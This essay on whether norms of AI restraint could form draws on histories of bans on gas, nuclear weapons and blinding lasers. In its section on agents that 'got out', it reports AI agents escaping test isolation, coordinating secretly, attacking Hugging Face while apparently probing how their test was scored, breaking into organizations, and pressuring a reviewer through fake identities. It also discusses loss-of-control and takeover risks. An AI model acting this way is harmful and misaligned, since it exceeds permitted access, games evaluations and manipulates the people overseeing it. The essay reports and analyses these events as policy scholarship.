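The compulsory rules Amodei wants would require legislators to act against a danger most voters have never seen. Campaigners against poison gas in the 1920s could point to veterans with ruined lungs, and campaigners against nuclear weapons to Hiroshima. If prohibitions depend on such visible harm, restraint on AI may not come until after a disaster.

*The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval Politika published in Russian, says one difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI has had no moment like the bombings of 1945, when fear turned into political action. Politicians therefore have to win support for controls while the threat still seems abstract. The essay adds that the world cannot wait for a moment like 1945. Garton Ash (2026), a British historian, reports in *Are we heading for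 an AI Hiroshima?* that Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks it will take a major crisis to make governments coordinate. He finds even this too optimistic, because he fears that rivalry between companies, and between the United States and China, would continue after an AI Hiroshima.

### What Hiroshima contributed

The bombing of Hiroshima alarmed people at once. Within days Freda Kirchwey, who edited an American magazine, wrote that humanity would sooner or later destroy itself unless a powerful international body took charge of the bomb. In 1946 a book of essays on the same theme, with contributions from Einstein and Oppenheimer, became a bestseller, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*.

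But this alarm was not yet a taboo. Most Americans approved of the bombings, and eight years later Eisenhower still hoped people would come to treat nuclear weapons like any others. A large number of deaths doesn't reliably produce a taboo either. American firebombs killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945, roughly as many as died at Hiroshima, yet incendiary bombs acquired no comparable stigma. Gas caused only about one per cent of military deaths in the First World War, while artillery, which was never banned, killed far more soldiers.

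Images of Hiroshima also took time to spread, because the American occupation authorities in Japan censored photographs and accounts of the victims for several years. John Hersey's report on six survivors, which filled an issue of the *New Yorker* in August 1946, gave many Americans their first close view of what the bomb did to people. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test scattered radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. The boat's radio operator died that September, and a Japanese petition against the bomb collected about 30 million signatures. Tannenwald dates the rise of the taboo to these years.

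One fisherman's death thus helped start a mass movement nine years after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It probably could not have done so without Hiroshima, which had already shown people what radiation did. The bombings gave campaigners evidence and witnesses, but the taboo also needed people to publicize them and governments that cared about the reaction.

### The ban on blinding lasers

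On 13 October 1995, governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them widely. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996), a law review article, calls this the first such early ban on a specific weapon in more than a hundred years. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in a statement published by the Acronym Institute, counted only one earlier ban of this kind. Both seem to leave out the Hague declaration on gas, perhaps because it failed.

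In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, gives an insider's account of the campaign. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. A few states interested in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. Sweden raised the matter twice at the United Nations and met the same indifference.

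The ICRC then searched the specialist literature, found signs that the weapons were real, and held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how lasers injure the eye and how blindness compares with other battlefield wounds, because opponents of a ban said it was better to be blinded than killed. Many officials accepted that the law should protect civilians but could not see why it should limit what armies did to enemy soldiers in battle. Lasers were hard to campaign against because they neither killed nor struck indiscriminately.

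The campaign against blinding lasers got its chance in 1993, when governments began arranging a conference to tighten the rules on landmines and Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. The ICRC looked for allies among doctors, veterans and organizations of blind people. In September 1994 it published an eight-page brochure on lasers, with a cover showing soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

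In the spring of 1995 a Chinese company, Norinco, offered a portable laser at an arms fair. Its sales leaflet listed injuring an enemy's eyes as one of the main uses. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck says this seemed discouraging at the time but helped the campaign against such weapons, because ministries could no longer treat them as a distant prospect.

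In January the United States was the only country to oppose any protocol on blinding lasers. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, which led the Pentagon to review them, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary in support of a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would support one. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called this a stunning reversal of a policy that had stood for 22 years. The conference adopted the laser protocol, but SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, recorded that the work on landmines remained unfinished.

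Blinding laser weapons had hardly any known victims by then. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995) describes an American soldier in the Kuwaiti desert in 1991 who was looking through a rangefinder when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. The ICRC considered him one of the first victims.

### How far the laser ban is a model

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) required armies to give up very little. They kept their other lasers and may use them even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. The ban protects only the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses, so a weapon designed to injure only people looking through binoculars arguably falls outside it. States may not transfer the banned weapons, but they may make them. Earlier drafts had a ban on production in brackets, which usually means that delegates had not agreed on it.

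Governments also had a selfish reason to agree. The new lasers were small enough to spread to many armies, so a country that fielded them could expect its own soldiers to face them. Governments have complied with the protocol fairly well since, but this has not required much restraint because ordinary rifles do most of what such a laser could do.

Blindness was easy to picture because everyone has been in the dark and can imagine staying there. A critic writing for Just Security finds it odd that the law lets armies kill people with lasers but not blind them. The critic also considers the ICRC's answer, that blindness leaves people almost wholly dependent on others, insulting to disabled people. The criticism has some merit, but it mainly shows that a prohibition can succeed without a consistent ranking of injuries, as Price argued about gas.

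The brochure's cover also shows that a campaign can use the memory of another weapon. The campaign for the laser ban drew on the catastrophe that gas had caused and did not need one caused by lasers.

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presents the ban on blinding lasers as a model for banning autonomous weapons in advance. Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, replies that the comparison does not address crucial distinctions. Military value is surely one such distinction, because autonomy makes drones harder to jam and lets one soldier direct many of them.

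A rule that keeps AI out of nuclear launch decisions is a much closer match to the laser protocol. Armies would lose little by accepting it, and its supporters can use the pictures from Hiroshima. A ban on superintelligence meets neither condition. It would also have to forbid building the system, whereas the laser protocol doesn't forbid making the weapons.

Still, even supporters of the broader restraints can take some encouragement from the arms fair. Governments took laser weapons seriously when a company tried to sell one, without waiting for thousands of soldiers to be blinded. The incidents of 2026 may similarly lead governments to take AI seriously.

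### The AI agents that got out

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, intruders attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, were probably responsible.

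The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. Garton Ash notes that the agents used the word "swarm" in their messages.

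Other developers had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Garton Ash also describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake online identities to pressure the human reviewer. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, models from Google and Meta have also left their test environments.

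The reported damage was small. According to the essay, the incidents are unlikely on their own to create lasting political pressure, because they caused no large-scale harm and were remote from most people's lives.

| | Victims | Bodily injury | From the act to the harm | Culprit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine attack, 1915 | Soldiers in trenches | Choking, many deaths | Minutes | German army |
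| *Lucky Dragon*, 1954 | 23 fishermen | Radiation sickness, one death | Hours to months | United States |
| Laser attack | The soldier it hits | Blindness | An instant | The army that fired |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | A company | None reported | A test, an escape, then a break-in | OpenAI, though nobody there ordered it |
| Anthropic's incidents, 2026 | Several organizations | None reported | A badly configured test, then a break-in | Anthropic, also without an order |

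The greatest weakness of a server attack as the basis for a taboo is its lack of human victims. Few people pity a company, and no photograph could show what happened.

Blame is easier to assign than it seems. When Garton Ash asked Claude whether the OpenAI agents had done wrong, Claude said yes but blamed the people who had trained them. Most people would probably agree, since they blame the owner of a dog that bites a child without first working out what the dog intended. OpenAI chose to run the test and failed to contain it, and an accident can be disgraceful when somebody was careless. That could support a norm against running dangerous tests without proper containment, which is narrower than a norm against building the systems.

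The causal chain at Hugging Face was also shorter than in the misuse cases that worry Gibbons, because there was no malicious user between the developer and the damage. But unlike witnesses to a gas attack, people still need a technical explanation to understand what the agents did.

AI has also harmed people in ways that come closer to the older cases. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old boy in California sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The case has an identifiable victim, and his parents hold one company responsible. Such cases may well create strong norms about chatbots and children, but they would not necessarily turn people against training larger models, just as anger over napalm did not turn people against aircraft.

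Some AI harms may never have an identifiable victim or date. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, compares AI's danger to nuclear winter rather than to a sudden nuclear attack. If the damage builds up over years, campaigners will have no single event to commemorate.

### The political response

The incidents prompted politicians to act, mostly through inquiries and voluntary promises. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of the month the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into several AI companies, though Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. By then Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but within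 days he signed the White House accord with six companies. In early October he appointed Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force".

The developers also paused some of their own work, and the US and Chinese governments discussed a channel for reporting incidents. None of these measures requires a developer to hold back a model.

This is modest compared with the aftermath of a real disaster, but it is far more than Sweden achieved in 1986. Few officials can now dismiss agents escaping from a test as science fiction. The incidents also affected some people inside the industry. Amodei cited the July attack when he called for a slowdown, and Garton Ash reports that more than a thousand employees of frontier companies have signed the letter asking for one. These people could become what Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs, although they still have no injury to show everyone else.

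### A disaster of the wrong size

More serious incidents are likely. Garton Ash puts the chance of some AI disaster above 90 per cent. He cites Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, who expects a major event affecting critical infrastructure within months. Such a disaster would help a taboo form only if it were bad enough to shock people, had a clear cause, and left a society able to respond.

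The LessWrong essay *narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* describes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a lucky warning. It says that AI might give no such warning, and that the first major catastrophe could be the last.

A simple model shows what this would mean. Suppose that survivable disasters clear enough to serve as a warning occur at an average rate of *a* per year, and disasters that end the chance to learn occur at a rate of *b*. If a norm takes *T* years to form after the warning, the probability that it forms in time is

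*a*/(*a* + *b*) × e^(−*bT*).

The first factor is the chance that the warning comes before a final disaster, and the second is the chance that no final disaster happens while the norm is forming. If warnings come every five years on average, final disasters come every fifty, and the norm takes ten years to form, the product is about 74 per cent. If the norm takes thirty years, it falls to about 50 per cent. If final disasters come every ten years on average, the product is about 25 per cent when the norm takes ten years and 3 per cent when it takes thirty.

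These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The model is also too pessimistic, because people would become more careful before the norm was complete. Its assumption that every warning leads to a norm is too optimistic, since a disaster might instead convince a government that it needs stronger AI for its own defence. Stalin reacted to Hiroshima in this way, speeding up the Soviet bomb programme within weeks.

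A near miss can prompt some of the restraint that a disaster would. In 1963, after the Cuban crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line between their governments and agreed to the partial test ban. But the public learned only decades later how close a Soviet submarine had come to firing a nuclear torpedo. The *Foreign Affairs* essay cites this and other narrow escapes as evidence that luck, as well as arms control, prevented nuclear war. The AI companies have been more open, since the world knew about the Hugging Face attack within days. If they kept reporting such failures promptly, people could learn from many small ones without suffering a large one.

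### Norms form slowly and AI changes fast

The laser ban was quick, taking nine years from Sweden's first proposal to the protocol. The nuclear taboo took about fifteen years to become recognizable, and chemical weapons law took most of a century to reach a ban on possession. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, as in the slower of the two cases set out earlier, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000 in nine years. By the time diplomats finished negotiating a ban based on today's most dangerous model, almost anyone could build a model like it.

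Rapid change also makes early warnings look foolish. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model nine months later, no disaster followed, and people still cite the episode as an example of exaggerated fear. A campaign that stigmatized one generation of models would risk the same embarrassment with each new release.

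AI is changing quickly, but nuclear weapons also changed enormously while the taboo against using them was forming. The hydrogen bomb that contaminated the *Lucky Dragon* was about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The taboo survived because it covered every nuclear weapon, regardless of size or design, and the larger explosions probably strengthened it. A restraint on AI would better withstand rapid change if its terms were equally stable. The rule that a human must decide on a nuclear launch would mean the same in 2046 as it does now, whatever machines can do by then, whereas experts would have to keep revising a compute threshold.

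## Does AI have features that favour restraint more than weapons did?

AI also has features that make restraint easier. A superintelligence might destroy the country that made it. Gas never threatened to do that, although it sometimes blew back over the troops who released it. A few companies make nearly all the chips that advanced AI needs. No government has a superintelligence to give up, and many of the people who understand the technology best want limits on it.

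### A danger to its builder

Some Americans want their country to build superintelligence before China does, as the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb before Germany could. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind this argument and try to show that those assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion.

The case for racing depends on superintelligence giving the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a leap in capability that is sudden, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and large enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The case also depends on governments understanding this and caring most about their own survival.

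If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, China would have good reason to attack American data centres before the project was finished. China might not attack if it did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but satellites would probably detect so much construction. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a close race with no time for caution. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect the American lead, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

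Winning the AI race could still endanger the United States. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat the American army if it escaped control. The sudden leap in capability that makes winning so valuable would leave little time to work out how to control the system, and a race would draw researchers away from that work. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system could overpower opponents at home as easily as those abroad, and American democracy might end.

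Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. This is an assurance game, which AI companies may also be playing. In their illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even quite imperfect verification would be enough.

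That conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for being left behind. If it were a loss of 50 points instead of 0, a state would need to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. A government that cares most about survival, as Katzke and Futerman assume governments do, might well see being left behind as that kind of loss. Their argument also does not apply to governments that expect AI to improve gradually, which have less reason both to race for superintelligence and to fear it.

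### How much danger is too much?

A simpler example shows how much depends on a government's estimate of the danger. Let restraint be worth 0. A state that races alone gains 20 if it keeps control of the system and loses 100 if it does not. If it puts the chance of losing control at *p*, racing is worth

20(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 20 − 120*p*.

Racing has a positive expected value only if *p* is below one in six. At 5 per cent the state expects to gain 14, and at 30 per cent it expects to lose 16. Two governments with the same values would therefore make opposite choices if one believed the optimists and the other the pessimists.

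| Believed chance of losing control | Racing | Restraint, if the rival is sure to hold back | Restraint, if the rival has a 20% chance of building it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +14 | 0 | −20 |
| One in six | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| 30% | −16 | 0 | −20 |
| 40% | −28 | 0 | −20 |

The basic example leaves out the fear that a rival will race. The last column adds it, assuming that the state would lose 100 points if a rival built superintelligence, whether or not the rival controlled it, and that the state could prevent this by building it first. A government that puts the risk at 30 per cent now races, because losing 16 points is better than losing 20. The break-even risk has doubled to one in three.

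Katzke and Futerman give a similar example, in which an American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. The government goes ahead, knowing that it risks human extinction. They present this as a reason to seek an agreement, and it is one, but it also shows that danger to the builder is not enough to produce restraint.

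The example also includes only the builder's losses, although the rest of humanity would share the disaster without having had a say. It leaves out the value of waiting, which gives researchers time to look for better methods of control and leaves the government free to build later.

Some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million. Calculations put the risk lower, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials in an AI race might accept a catastrophic risk above ten per cent if the alternative were falling behind a rival.

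### Who thinks the risk is small?

The three worry most about a fast loop in which AI systems do all the research on their successors. They think humans would probably lose control if such a loop started at full speed with today's safeguards. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who sees little precedent for less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones.

Sceptics disagree for different reasons. In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people and other social animals evolved a drive to dominate, and that a machine would lack this drive unless somebody built it in. Critics usually reply that a machine might still seek power as a means to whatever goal it had. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread slowly enough for people to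 control it by fairly ordinary means. Developers such as Amodei take the danger seriously but think careful engineering can overcome it.

Most researchers fall somewhere between the extremes. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. Both figures are below one in six, so with the invented payoffs above, the median researcher would race if nobody else did. The survey did not ask about a race, which would presumably raise the risk, and opinions may have changed since. Still, it suggests that many well-informed people see a serious danger, but not quite enough of one to stop a determined government.

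### Chips from a few suppliers

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. This gives governments a control point that they never had with poison gas, because factories in dozens of countries could make the ingredients.

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They cite analyses that found a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the computing used to train a model and its performance on standard tests. Sellers would need a licence for each transfer, and officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Software built into a chip could switch off its main functions if somebody moved it to a forbidden country. These measures are mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states.

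The concentration of advanced chip supply may not last, because using it against a country gives that country a reason to end it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and the Chinese foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Asia Times (2026) describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says Chinese firms have ordered few of the Nvidia chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to develop their own. He thinks they are probably many years behind, though he has an interest in defending his government's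 policy.

Even while chip production stays concentrated, that concentration supports only enforced restraint. A country that can't buy chips has not chosen restraint, and inspectors who know where the chips are may still not know what they are being used for. Supply controls did, however, slow the spread of nuclear weapons while the norm against acquiring them was becoming established. Chip controls could similarly give a norm on AI time to develop, but they would need to look less like one competitor's attempt to hold back another.

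### Nothing to give up yet

States find it much easier to abandon a weapon they have not finished. Sweden, South Korea and Brazil, among others, ended work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Only South Africa has built its own nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it. Once a weapon exists, officers train with it, allies rely on it, and factories and towns depend on it for income. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no military would have to rewrite its war plans to do without it.

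Katzke and Futerman think this would also make a ban easier to verify. They apply the two dimensions that led Vaynman and Volpe to expect failure for AI in general. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would be easier to recognize than ordinary AI work because it would need the largest data centres, and that no economy would depend on superintelligence until somebody had built it. Governments could protect their secrets by keeping these data centres separate from the ones their armies use. Katzke and Futerman admit that the outlook would worsen if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips.

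The point about dependence is sound, but the point about recognition looks weaker than it did in 2024, because the companies pursuing superintelligence use much of the same equipment to serve paying customers.

The lack of an arsenal is also a temporary advantage, and it may end without anyone noticing. A nuclear test shows that a country has the bomb, whereas AI could pass human ability in one field after another, and businesses and armies could come to depend on each improvement. The advantage is already gone for autonomous weapons, which several armies own. Even Hendrycks and colleagues, who fear superintelligence, call the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential.

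### Researchers who want limits

In July 1945, about seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to drop the bomb unless Japan had refused published terms of surrender. It did not reach him in time. Many AI researchers, by contrast, are calling for limits before anyone has built the systems they fear. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the three most-cited AI researchers, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, have all warned that runaway AI research could lead to human extinction.

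In an essay on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, said he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times smarter than they are (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). He said nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

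A minister cannot easily dismiss Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI by saying he doesn't understand the technology. Researchers like him also have a receptive audience, since most Americans want AI to slow down and the heads of two leading companies have called for the same.

Their influence could fade, however. Engineers who become alarmed tend to leave the companies, and the colleagues who stay or replace them are likely to be less worried. Researchers are also supposed to change their minds when the evidence changes. If new methods of control seemed to work, many of the same people would say that the limits could be lifted. Because their support depends on the evidence, it is unlikely to turn into a taboo by itself.

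### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Wang and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. They do not expect governments to hold back voluntarily. They argue that armies want exactly the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that states will restrain one another by threatening sabotage. Other states have reason to stop a rival from building a superintelligence, because the rival could lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate them. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

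The attacks would escalate. Spies would read a developer's messages, and hackers or bribed employees might then quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or power supply with malicious software, and later resort to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat is already credible because data centres are so hard to protect. Putting one deep underground could take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and spies could still get in.

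One proposal is to postpone superintelligence through a standoff in which states could attack each other's data centres. States would make clear to one another what steps they might take, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The proposal compares this to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. Inspections would help states avoid attacking data centres that only serve consumers. The standoff is not meant to last for decades.

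This is enforced restraint, because a state holds back only for fear that others will wreck its project. Unlike the danger to the builder, this threat also restrains leaders who think AI is safe. In the earlier example, a government that saw a 5 per cent risk expected to gain 14 points by racing. If sabotage would instead leave it 10 points worse off, racing is no longer worthwhile once it puts the chance of a successful attack above about 58 per cent.

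Governments might not carry out these attacks. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an explosion that nobody can mistake, whereas a government would have to order sabotage based on an estimate of what a training run might produce. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Katzke and Futerman consider attacks on AI projects a likely route to war between great powers. That danger is a reason for restraint, but the threat of attack is hardly a stable way to maintain it.

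Sabotage would do little to make superintelligence seem wrong. Hurd reported that coercion tends to breed resentment, and repeated attacks might make data centres seem like ordinary military targets. A nuclear taboo did develop alongside deterrence, but other people were working to build it at the time.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the US. Both governments feared that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai predicted that the talks would lean towards trade, because trade negotiators were coordinating them.

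When Xi visited Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Shortly before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

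The Trump administration calls AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. This could make it harder for campaigners to explain a ban on superintelligence, because the word would also cover the chatbots people already have.

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. In remarks at the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and called it almost completely good, but said it needed watching.

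The next day, Bessent announced on television that the two governments had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said the agreement also rules out letting AI act alone in major operations. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control but gives no specific military limits, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. TechRadar points out that the two governments have not yet defined a major operation or settled how much a human must do.

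None of this limits what either country may build. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. So far, the dialogue serves interests both governments already have, such as keeping dangerous tools away from criminals and avoiding an accidental war.

Still, Xi has now affirmed human control with American presidents of both parties, first over nuclear weapons and then, if Bessent's account is right, over major military operations. The first promises about gas were also easy to make, and they gained authority through repetition. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A written text on military AI would give later governments a commitment to repeat.

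### Can fear become conviction?

A state that avoids building superintelligence because it might lose control of it resembles one that avoids using gas because the wind might blow it back on its own troops. Both are acting out of self-interest, but their reasons can become moral over time. An army that first gave up gas for practical reasons can end up regarding it as disgraceful. Similarly, if a halt on superintelligence lasted for twenty years, engineers would train under it, officials would build careers on enforcing it, and few people would remember working any other way.

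In 1974 leading biologists called for a pause on some experiments that combined genes from different species, because they feared creating new diseases. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the following year, scientists replaced the pause with safety rules. No disaster followed, the experiments proved useful, and American officials relaxed most of the rules within about a decade. The restraint had depended on how dangerous people thought the experiments were, so it weakened when they came to think the danger was smaller.

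That was reasonable, because the experiments were safer than people had feared. With AI, the estimate could fall while the danger remained. Suppose leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that current methods of control would fail on a superintelligence. They also assume that, if the methods are flawed, each weaker generation of models has a 20 per cent chance of revealing it. After four generations without trouble, their estimate drops to about 15 per cent. That is below one in six, so racing now seems worth the risk. But if the flaw shows up only in a superintelligence, those four generations are no evidence against it, and the estimate should still be 30 per cent.

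A long halt could have a similar effect. While it worked, there would be no disaster to remind people why they had accepted it.

Restraint would be more durable if it rested on an objection that better engineering could not remove. The American planners who rejected Cohen's devices in 1965 had such an objection, since their decision no longer depended on how much damage a particular nuclear explosion would do. Wang's complaint about a handover might be another, as someone can object to machines running society even if the machines behave well. The fear that a superintelligence would give a few people unlimited power might also qualify, because the danger grows if those people can control the superintelligence. But this fear will probably persuade citizens more easily than their leaders, since a leader may expect to be one of the few.
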